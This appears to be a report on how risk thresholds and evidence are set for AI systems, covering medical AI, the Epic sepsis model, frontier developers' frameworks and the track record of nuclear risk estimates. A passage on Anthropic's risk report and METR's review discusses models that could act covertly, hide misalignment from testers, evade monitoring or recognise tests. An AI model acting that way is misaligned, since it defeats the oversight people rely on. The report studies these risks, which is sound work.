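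The evidence for software that reads scans is usually a test of its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it does not flag). HealthPNX, which the FDA cleared in 2019, flags suspected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. In a test on 588 scans, its sensitivity and specificity were both about 93%. At the example hospital, that would mean about 28 missed collapses and 1,370 false alarms a year.

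Meeting a goal for these risk indicators does not guarantee an acceptable level of harm. ContaCT, a program that looks for signs of a stroke, had to show sensitivity and specificity both above 80% in its 2018 test. If the chest-scan software only just met that goal, it would miss 80 collapses a year. Under the earlier assumptions, those misses would lead to eight serious harms, compared with five before the hospital had the software. The FDA can accept such a goal for software that only moves urgent scans to the front of the queue, because radiologists still read the other scans as usual. The goal would be too low if radiologists read unflagged scans less carefully.

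The FDA set goals of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity for IDx-DR, which it authorised in 2018 to detect diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images. In a trial with 900 people at ten clinics, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%. However, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity went down to 81.8%, so the trial did not show with 95% confidence that the true sensitivity was above the goal.

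### Approving updates in advance

Makers of AI software often want to retrain it on new data, but an update that could significantly affect safety normally needs a new FDA review. Since a change in the law in December 2022, a maker can avoid this by getting approval for a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes which changes the maker intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what their benefits and risks are. An invented plan for Design A, the version with the lower alarm threshold, might include these entries:

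| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Retraining on scans from new portable scanners |
| Test data | 471 new scans of collapsed lungs and 5,000 scans without one, none of them used in training or earlier tests |
| Required result | No more than 6 misses, and false alarms on no more than 8.2% of scans without a collapse |
| If the update fails | Hospitals keep the old version, and the maker records the failure |
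| After release | The maker tells hospitals what has changed and compares the miss rate with the previous version's |
| Not covered | Detecting other diseases, or use on children |

If the retrained software misses five collapses and meets the limit for false alarms, the maker can release it without asking the FDA again. If it misses seven, the maker can't release it, even if the maker believes the seventh miss was due to chance. Software that also detected pneumonia would need a separate review because the plan doesn't cover that use.

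The required result should be fixed in absolute terms. If the plan instead allowed each update's miss rate to be up to half a percentage point higher than the previous version's, five updates could raise the rate from 2.5% to 5% without breaking the rule. Performance could decline in the same gradual way when the FDA compares each new device with an earlier one that was itself slightly worse than its predecessor.

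The tests in the plan do not cover how radiologists respond to an update, so the maker still has to monitor that after release.

### How good is the evidence behind approved devices?

In *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), Wu, Wu and colleagues examined public summaries for 130 AI devices that the FDA approved or cleared between 2015 and 2020. The makers of 126 devices reported only retrospective tests, which use data collected before the test began. Such tests can measure whether software recognises a disease, but not whether the software helps doctors make better decisions. The summaries for 93 devices did not report a test at more than one site.

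To find out why the number of test hospitals matters, the researchers trained their own programs to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays from one hospital and tested them at others. Accuracy fell substantially, so a good result at one hospital is weak evidence that a program will work well at another. The FDA may have seen more evidence than the summaries contain, but hospitals usually have to rely on what is public.

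*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) examined recalls among 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of the devices had been recalled, 182 times in total. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common reason was a wrong diagnosis or measurement. Devices without reported clinical tests were more likely to be recalled.

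This pattern suggests that better testing would catch some faults earlier, but doesn't prove it, because the devices that makers tested on patients may differ from the rest in other ways. The number of recalls is also a poor measure of harm. A recall may be for a minor software fix, and a dangerous device may stay on the market because nobody has noticed its errors. Under 7% of the devices had been recalled, but many were too new to have much of a record.

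### The sepsis model

Epic, a US company whose software stores patient records for many hospitals, also supplied a model that warns of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals used the model, although the FDA had not reviewed it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

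Researchers at Michigan measured how well Epic's sepsis model ranked patients, using a statistic called the AUC. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but the AUC at Michigan was 0.63.

At the alarm threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged 18% of all hospital stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so doctors would have had to check about eight patients to find one case. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 whom doctors had not already given antibiotics in time. A hospital that used Epic's figures in a risk model would therefore have greatly overestimated how many patients the warnings could help.

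A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024), helps to explain the gap. The model's AUC was 0.87 using scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 using only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 using only scores from before doctors had ordered a blood test for infection. The model seems to have partly picked up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, and it was least accurate before then, when a warning would have been most useful.

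An inaccurate model can still be useful if people respond well to it. In a randomised trial at an emergency department in Cleveland, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) gave doctors and pharmacists the model's warnings for some patients but not for others. Patients in the warning group received antibiotics after 2.3 hours on average, compared with 3.0 hours for the rest. Time to antibiotics is a closer measure of the hospital's goal than an AUC is. However, the trial took place at only one hospital, and the pharmacists' involvement may explain much of the benefit.

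In 2022, Epic revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The same year, the FDA included sepsis alarms among the products it regards as medical devices in its guidance on software that supports medical decisions.

### What makes these fields easier to assess

In both fields, people can count many of the harms. Road deaths are too rare to settle whether Waymo's cars are safer, but injury crashes are common enough to show a clear difference. Hospitals can check which patients developed sepsis. An employer using a CV-screening tool can count rejections but rarely learns which rejected applicants would have done the job well.

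Human drivers and doctors also provide a baseline, although choosing the right one takes work. Without a baseline, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would seem alarming, and the sepsis model's correct warnings would seem more valuable than they were. General-purpose models have no such baseline for many of their uses.

NHTSA and the FDA also know their industries and can demand data from them. Waymo's crash counts come from reports that NHTSA requires of every company with automated cars, so other researchers can check them. Required reporting is limited when a company leaves out the most important fact, as Cruise did. But the regulators could compare Cruise's account with video of the crash, and California could take its cars off the road.

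## How do developers of frontier models set thresholds and decide on release?

For most new frontier models, the company decides whether to release the model and needs no authority's permission. It decides under a framework that it has written and usually published, which serves as its acceptability criterion. Most companies use capability thresholds in these frameworks, which are levels of model ability that trigger safeguards or stop a release. The frameworks rarely set a limit on harm.

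### Two kinds of threshold

A risk threshold limits how likely and how large a harm may be. For example, a company could require that its model not raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack causing at least $1 billion in damage by more than one percentage point. A capability threshold for the same danger could be the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. Testers can check for that ability before release, but the chance of a billion-dollar attack also depends on how many criminals use the model and how well their targets defend themselves.

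In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that companies should use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. The company first chooses a risk threshold. It then builds a risk model of the main ways the AI model's abilities could lead to the harm. Finally, it looks for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the threshold without added safeguards.

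Suppose that 50 criminal groups attempt such an attack each year and that, without AI, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success (these figures are invented). The chance of at least one success in a year is then about 0.5%. A model that tripled each group's chance would raise this to about 1.5%, the most the risk threshold allows. The company would therefore set the capability threshold at the test score where experts expect a model to triple each group's chance. If safeguards kept 45 of the groups from using the model, the other five could become 21 times as likely to succeed before the yearly chance reached 1.5%. The company could then release a much more capable model, provided that the safeguards worked this well.

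The example also shows a weakness of capability thresholds. If the number of groups grew from 50 to 100, a model that tripled their chances would add two percentage points instead of one, although its test scores would be the same.

One reason Koessler and colleagues give for starting from risk is that limits expressed in deaths or dollars let a company be equally strict about cyberattacks and biological weapons, whereas separate capability thresholds may allow far more risk in one area than in the other. Another is that starting from risk makes a company consider how likely a disaster is. In 2024, companies mostly asked only whether a capability could lead to disaster, which can make a threshold too strict if few attackers would get access to the model.

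The main argument against risk thresholds is that the estimates are unreliable. There are few past incidents, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about attackers. A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to underestimate the risk. One remedy is to have different assessors estimate each stage of an attack, so that no single assessor can steer the total. Koessler and colleagues conclude that companies should rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, and that regulators would have the most legitimacy to define risk thresholds. SaferAI has since built risk models for cyberattacks, which shows that a company could build the risk model in the second step but does not show that its totals would be accurate.

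The company also has to decide which risks its threshold covers and over what period. A limit that covers fewer kinds of accident should be stricter. The US space industry once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and the blast from a rocket launch. A single limit of 100 in a million for all three, roughly the sum of the old limits, later replaced them. A limit on harm within 12 months fits a company's yearly planning, but would leave out a biological weapon that took three years to make.

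If a company's threshold limits only the risk that its model adds, the company must also choose a baseline, either a world without AI or one where attackers can already use competitors' models. If five companies each add one percentage point of risk, they add about five in total, but under the second baseline each can treat the risk from the other four as already present.

### The frameworks of three companies

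The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets thresholds for four dangers. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The third concerns AI systems that people rely on so heavily that the systems could carry out sabotage with catastrophic results later. The fourth concerns AI that automates research, especially AI research. An earlier version, examined by Jackson and colleagues, also described dangerous cyber abilities, which are not among these four.

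OpenAI has two levels for each danger, "High" and "Critical", and Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The table gives examples from Anthropic's July 2026 policy and from the OpenAI and Google frameworks that Jackson and colleagues compared in January 2026.

| Company | Example of a threshold | Numbers | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Cost within a factor of 5; a doubling | Stronger security, logging of all critical development work, and outside review of its risk reports |
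| OpenAI (High) | AI automates whole cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets | None | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI (Critical) | AI finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help | None | Safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind | AI gives enough help with major cyberattacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | None | Review of a safety case before release |

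None of these thresholds includes a probability of harm. Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm, but it doesn't specify how much harm is "severe".

The tests behind a threshold can also change from one model to the next. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance and began to require an argument that a model is far enough from each threshold. It reasoned that fixed tests can miss new dangers or be too strict, and that its most accurate tests change often. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer, because the science of testing was too immature to justify a precise number. Choosing tests for each model lets testers use the best methods available, but it removes the protection of tests fixed beforehand, which the AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

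Anthropic also changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Before February 2026, it promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to the recommendations by itself. It argues that if one careful company paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace of development. It still promises that, as long as it clearly leads the field, it will delay a model that crosses the research threshold until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. A similar promise applies if all its competitors have strong safety measures.

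The argument about competitors is plausible, but every company can use it. Koessler and colleagues warned that each developer could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this in two ways. The company must state the absolute risk even when it argues that it adds little to the industry's total. If that argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report.

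### Numbers in cyber thresholds

A few companies put numbers in their cyber thresholds. Jackson and colleagues found that Magic, a small AI developer, set one at a tenfold fall in what an expert attacker would have to spend to find new software flaws or break critical infrastructure. Meta's framework refers to flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find. xAI defines a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI once proposed a threshold at which AI would more than double an operator's productivity on key hacking tasks. It later removed that threshold, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why.

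These figures measure cost, time or the size of a harm, but none gives a likelihood. Magic comes close by describing a talented computer science student who spends three months and $1 million on computing and has a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure, but one tester could take that to mean 10% and another 60%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a useful standard: several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict on a model. Words such as "meaningful" and "material", which Jackson and colleagues found in many frameworks, do not meet this standard.

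They also criticize what companies compare and count. Many frameworks focus on spectacular new attacks and may overlook gradual improvements in ordinary ones. Some do not say whether the user is a beginner or an expert. Many also compare a new model with earlier AI instead of with a world without AI, which makes a series of small increases in risk easy to accept.

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the companies' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, acknowledges that the ambiguity of "significant" is an open problem that leaves developers to use their own judgement. It still favours capability thresholds as a compromise, because the computing power used in training is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of risk, while risk itself is hard to estimate reliably. It finds that most frameworks have thresholds for AI that lets people with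 little expertise carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, and for AI that carries out whole cyberattacks on its own.

### A doubling that is hard to measure

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows that even a numerical threshold can leave room for dispute. One way to cross it is for AI to double the rate of AI progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two did before. If a normal year's progress equaled the gain from using nine times the computing power, a year at the doubled rate would equal the gain from using 81 times (9 × 9). The new rate must be double both the rate that Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate over at least three model generations without much help from AI. Automation must also be a plausible cause of the increase.

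In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up AI research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites this estimate in objecting to Anthropic's decision that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold. A factor of 1.9 does not necessarily put Anthropic 95% of the way to the threshold, because if research were becoming harder, AI could double its speed relative to research without AI while progress stayed at its old pace. Anthropic's policy states that such a doubling would not count, because the threshold is meant to detect progress that feeds on itself.

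That reason is coherent, and Anthropic wrote it into the policy in July, before judging this model. But it had already revised the threshold in April, and it acknowledges that the idea has been hard to turn into a test. Revising a threshold twice in a year makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the new definition is better or just more convenient for the company.

An outside test gave some support to Anthropic's decision. METR (2026) tested the model in September, before its release, and thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, though METR was not certain. METR was not paid. It used the same kind of interface that customers use and received some information from Anthropic. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

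### From a biological threat to a release

Anthropic's biological thresholds describe two kinds of attacker. The lower threshold, CB-1, concerns people with a basic technical education who want to make a known chemical or biological weapon. The higher one, CB-2, concerns a well-resourced team that wants to develop a new weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19. Such a team might have millions of dollars but lack one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could design the weapon. A model crosses CB-2 if it can take that specialist's place. The baseline is a world with only the best AI of 2023, so improvements since then count towards the threshold.

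The most direct evidence on beginners comes from an uplift trial, which compares people who have help from AI with people who don't. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models or the internet alone. Together, the tasks resembled the steps needed to produce a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, not a significant difference.

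So few people succeeded that the trial could not rule out a large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group to about 7 in favour of the AI group, and a 7-point advantage would roughly double the internet group's success rate of 6.6%. Hong and colleagues also pooled the separate tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A trial would need about 640 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

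The models in the trial were also more than a year old by November 2026. In September, Anthropic had judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 met CB-1, meaning it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. This judgement is consistent with the trial, which tested weaker models and did not rule out a substantial effect. But Anthropic based it on other evidence, and on a decision to add safeguards before anyone had demonstrated the uplift in a laboratory.

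For CB-2, Anthropic could hardly run a trial in which teams develop a real weapon. It had teams work on substitute problems with Mythos 5.2. One involved bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another involved rare-earth elements. Mowshowitz quotes the results from Anthropic's system card, the document it publishes with a new model:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest score for whether a plan was feasible | 3 out of 10 |
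| Estimated time to produce the same work without the model | 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Participants who thought the task impossible in 16 hours without the model | 13 of 16 (bacteriophages), 14 of 16 (rare earths) |

The first result suggests a low risk and the other two a rising one. Sixteen hours is two working days, so the graders thought the model cut the time teams needed by more than 85%. Yet even the best plan was unlikely to work. Anthropic's explanation is that the model can search the literature and do calculations but often misjudges which ideas are new and which technical details matter. A specialist is valuable mainly for that kind of judgement, so the feasibility score is probably the better indicator for CB-2. However, the score also depends on the teams, who reported practical problems with the software that may have held them back.

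Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but asks what higher number would have changed the decision, and doubts that these tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic could have set a simple limit, for instance that no plan may score more than 5 out of 10 for feasibility. Without one, readers can see that the numbers are rising but not how close they are to a level that would change the decision.

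Outsiders had raised similar concerns about the previous model. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises Anthropic for relying on tests with possibly fewer than ten human experts and for lacking an outside check. With so few experts, one especially strong or weak team could change the result.

Anthropic's safeguards do not depend solely on whether it decides a model has crossed CB-2. In June 2026, it decided that Claude Mythos 5 had not, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than before. It released the version for general use, Claude Fable 5, with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same two-version arrangement for the November release. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos,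 the same model with fewer restrictions.

Anthropic acts before a model crosses a threshold, which reduces the harm if it misjudges whether the model has crossed it but also burdens biologists who ask harmless questions. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes making this practice explicit. Developers would keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add warning levels between them, based on which obstacles to making a weapon a model has removed. Outsiders could also use these levels to check whether safeguards had kept up with the model's abilities.

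The threat model describes who might cause harm, the tests measure how much the AI model helps them, and experts judge whether that help is too much. The decision does not depend on a published probability of an attack at any point in this sequence.

### An outside review of a risk report

Anthropic publishes a risk report on its models as a group every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight main claims in its argument about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Three of these are that models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", and that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed.

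These three claims are probably not independent, because a model that could act covertly could also hide its misalignment from testers and evade the monitoring. Readers cannot work out from words such as "very unlikely" how much this dependence raises the overall risk.

METR reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk was low as of July, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

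Anthropic acknowledges some of these problems. Its report lists as limitations that models may be better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes, that their abilities may change suddenly, and that they may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks. In its policy, Anthropic also says it expects the case for safety to rely heavily on models' limited abilities at first and to need stronger evidence later. The two organisations therefore agree on the risk in July but differ in how confident they are in the methods behind that conclusion.

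The argument that a model poses low risk because its abilities are limited becomes weaker as models become more capable. In September, METR found Mythos 5.2 substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on tasks whose answers testers can check. If METR is right that safeguards and training contributed less to the low risk than limited abilities did, Anthropic needs better evidence about safeguards and training before it can conclude that much more capable models also pose low risk.

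METR's review also shows why assessors need access to confidential material, since the withheld examples changed METR's view of the monitoring. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if a model has crossed the research threshold and the public report leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

### Can one measure stand for risk?

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

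Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Testers give the model part of a text and record the probability *p* that it assigned to each word that actually came next. For *N* words,

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*)

If a model gave three successive words probabilities of 50%, 25% and 12.5%, its perplexity would be 4, as if it had been choosing at random among four equally likely words each time. A lower figure means better predictions, so a limit on capability would be a level below which perplexity may not fall. (In practice, models predict pieces of words.)

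This measure takes few resources to use, changes smoothly, and doesn't saturate as a benchmark does once a model has solved it. Companies also would not have to agree on what counts as a "significant" increase in an attacker's ability.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own perplexity figures four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A developer could, for example, make a model worse at predicting the test texts without making it worse at hacking. Kaplan also expects a limit to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. That can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary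 text.

Training compute has a similar weakness. Kaplan reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold above which California's main duties apply. Koessler and colleagues recommended using compute only as a first filter to identify models that need closer examination. Perplexity could serve the same purpose, since a sudden improvement would be a good reason to run more tests. But it would be too indirect a measure of harm to set a limit on risk, because two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in what they can do, who can use them and how well their safeguards work.

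### Do these thresholds weaken safety practice?

A broader criticism is that AI companies should not invent their own thresholds at all. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have replaced established safety methods with vaguer ones. Nuclear and defence engineers have to show that a system meets limits that society has come to accept. Khlaaf and West object that AI developers instead justify looser standards by citing an arms race and speculative threats to human existence, which removes life-and-death decisions from democratic debate. They are especially worried that armed forces will adopt general-purpose models that could not meet the usual limits.

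The best argument for companies setting their own thresholds, rather than adopting established limits from other industries, is that the two address different dangers. An aviation-style limit on failures works for a system with a defined job, but it does not measure how much a chatbot would help someone make a weapon, because the chatbot causes that harm by working well. Developers also cannot yet show that the chance of an attack made with a chatbot's help is below one in a million, as a nuclear operator might for an accident. Requiring such proof would mean either releasing no models that could give such help or accepting unreliable figures.

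This reply applies to the release of a general-purpose model, but not to its use in a weapon or a power station. Engineers can define the task and what counts as failure in those settings, and Khlaaf and West make a strong case that the usual limits should apply there. A model could be below every threshold in its developer's framework because it doesn't help attackers, and still make far too many mistakes to choose a military target.

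## How accurate have quantitative risk assessments been?

Most estimates of AI risk are too recent to compare with what happened. Nuclear engineers have made similar estimates for half a century, and their record gives some idea of how wrong such estimates can be.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. For the 100 reactors that the US expected to have by about 1980, that meant one core melt in 200 years.

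In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported on the study to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The group considered the method sound and wanted engineers to use it more widely. It could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that their uncertainty ranges were "greatly understated".

One weakness was the treatment of failures with a shared cause. If two safeguards each fail one time in 1,000, the chance that both fail is one in a million if they are independent, and one in 1,000 if they always fail together. When the authors did not know where between these limits the truth lay, they could take the geometric mean:

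√(10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1 in 32,000

Nothing about the plant's wiring or layout enters this figure, so it could be wrong by a factor of about 30 in either direction.

In January 1979, the Commission said it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable. Ten weeks later, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* points out that the study's finding that most of the risk came from seemingly minor events proved more reliable than its overall figure. Regulators had concentrated on catastrophic failures. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, and operators who misunderstood their instruments cut back the emergency cooling.

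In 1982, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory checked the accident rate against US reactor incidents from 1969 to 1979, including near misses. They weighted each incident by its estimated chance of leading to severe core damage. Three Mile Island counted as one accident, and an incident in which the remaining safeguards had a one-in-ten chance of failing counted as a tenth. Dividing the total by the years of reactor operation gave 1.7 to 4.5 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, at least 30 times the 1975 figure. The nuclear industry's safety institute thought the new estimate was far too high.

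The longer record is also hard to interpret. The table compares it with the 1975 estimate but leaves out partial melts at a few early reactors.

| Record | Reactor-years | Core melts expected | Accidents with core melts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, to 2026 | About 5,000 | 0.25 | 1 |
| World, to the Fukushima accident in 2011 | About 14,500 | 0.7 | 3, involving five reactors |

If the estimate were right, there would be a 22% chance of at least one accident in the US record, but only a 4% chance of three or more in the world record. The worldwide rate was therefore probably higher than 1 in 20,000. This counts only partly against the study, because it examined two American reactors and did not cover designs like Chernobyl's. The US record alone is compatible with any rate between about 1 in 900 and 1 in 200,000, so fifty years of operation have not shown whether the estimate was right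 for American reactors.

The space shuttle allows a better comparison because it had more accidents for its number of flights. After the Challenger disaster in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. A 1995 risk model estimated roughly 1 in 130. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The 1995 estimate was within a factor of two of that rate, though the modellers already knew about Challenger. The managers' estimate was too low by a factor of more than 1,000.

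### Different teams, different answers

Another way to test a method is to have several teams apply it to the same plant. In the European ASSURANCE project, which ended in 2001, seven teams assessed one ammonia storage facility. Their frequency estimates for some accidents differed by a factor of 1,000 or more.

The teams agreed much more closely on which accidents would have the worst consequences. But the ranking of accidents could change completely depending on whether a team considered probability as well as consequences. The organisers found the sources of disagreement by splitting each calculation into smaller parts and comparing the intermediate results. They could not have done this if the seven teams had each given only a rating of "low" or "medium".

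A spread this wide is a serious problem for a regulator with a fixed limit. If the limit for an accident is 1 in 100,000 a year, and competent teams' estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million, whether the plant passes depends on which team the company hires.

### Risk matrices can rank risks wrongly

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a risk matrix, like the UK's grid of likelihood and impact, can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. A matrix is therefore not necessarily a safer choice when the numbers are this uncertain.

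Take a simple matrix that splits likelihood at 50% and severity at 50 serious harms. It rates a risk "Low" if both are below the split, "Medium" if one is above it, and "High" if both are. With invented figures, it gives these ratings:

| Risk | Likelihood | Serious harms if it happens | Rating | Expected serious harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 15 | Medium | 9 |
| B | 40% | 35 | Low | 14 |
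| C | 15% | 60 | Medium | 9 |

Risk B has the lowest rating but the highest expected harm. A manager who dealt with "Medium" risks first would do worse than one who chose at random. Cox showed that ratings can be worse than random when severe events tend to be rare and mild ones common, as they are in many fields.

The expected harms in the last column reveal the mistake only if the inputs are reasonably accurate. B's expected harm is about 1.6 times that of A or C, so a twofold error could reverse the order. With estimates as uncertain as those for the ammonia plant, neither the matrix nor the multiplication would reliably rank three risks this close together.

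### Experts who expected AI to progress more slowly

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

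Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team by April 2025.

Other forecasts also underestimated how fast AI would progress. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, the generalists gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The experts in GovAI's study of computer worms also seem to have expected the key hacking ability to arrive later than it did.

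All three cases concern how soon AI would gain an ability, so they don't show that the experts also underestimated the harm. The later laboratory trial with novices was too small to settle whether they did. The experts may have expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, but also assumed too readily that an AI with a high test score would help people make a virus.

The 1.5% itself is almost impossible to check, because about 250 years would have to pass without such an epidemic before the record favoured 0.3% over 1.5% by 20 to 1.

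### How well do simulated experts match human ones?

In SaferAI's cyber study, the simulated experts' probabilities were always within 15% of the human experts', but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were much lower. Murray and colleagues also found that the human experts' estimates had longer upper tails as AI became more capable, but the simulated experts' estimates did not. The simulated experts could therefore understate the worst cases as well as the average.

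In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) repeated two SaferAI studies with newer methods. Fritz also co-wrote the cyber study. In the first SaferAI study, experts estimated the chance that attackers would succeed in developing malware with help from AI. A panel simulated by GPT-5.1 differed from one human panel by 5 percentage points on average, and one simulated by Claude Opus 4.1 differed by 12.8. But the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points, so agreement with either is weak evidence of accuracy.

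In a test with known answers, the simulated experts predicted AI systems' scores on three hacking benchmarks from other systems' scores. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average error was about 4.5 to 6 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other scores. However, the ranges the simulated experts considered plausible contained the true score in only 39–80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Predicting a benchmark score from similar scores is also much easier than predicting what criminals will do.

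The second study revealed a problem with the wording of one question. The experts were shown a 30% chance that a victim pays a ransom and an average payment of $550,000, and had to estimate how AI would change the payment. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two figures and used the result, $165,000, as their baseline. A risk model that multiplied by 30% again would count that chance twice and understate the expected ransom by 70%. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median.

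Having a model play several invented specialists adds less variety than it seems to. After a round of feedback, estimates from different specialists played by the same model differed by 0.5 percentage points on average, while estimates from the same specialist played by different models differed by 4.4. Analysts who want independent opinions would do better to use several models than to invent more specialists for one.

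SaferAI's test of a human reviewer has similar limits. The reviewer caught all three estimates that SaferAI had falsified, but a reviewer who misses 63% of such errors would still have a 5% chance of doing so. The test also cannot detect mistakes that the reviewer and the modellers share. Murray and colleagues warn that a reviewer who sees a finished risk model may stay too close to its figures, and suggest having several experts build their own models first.

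### Checking a forecast of something that has not happened

Analysts normally validate a risk model by comparing its predictions with outcomes, as insurers do with floods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a 2026 workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues, explains that analysts cannot do this for catastrophic AI risks without the outcomes that the models are supposed to help prevent. The 22 experts at the workshop did not agree on what other evidence would be enough.

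Data on ordinary cybercrime are only a partial substitute. Estimates of the damage from the same incidents vary widely between sources, and records often don't show whether the attackers used AI. As AI becomes part of most attackers' work, fewer attacks without AI will also be available as a baseline.

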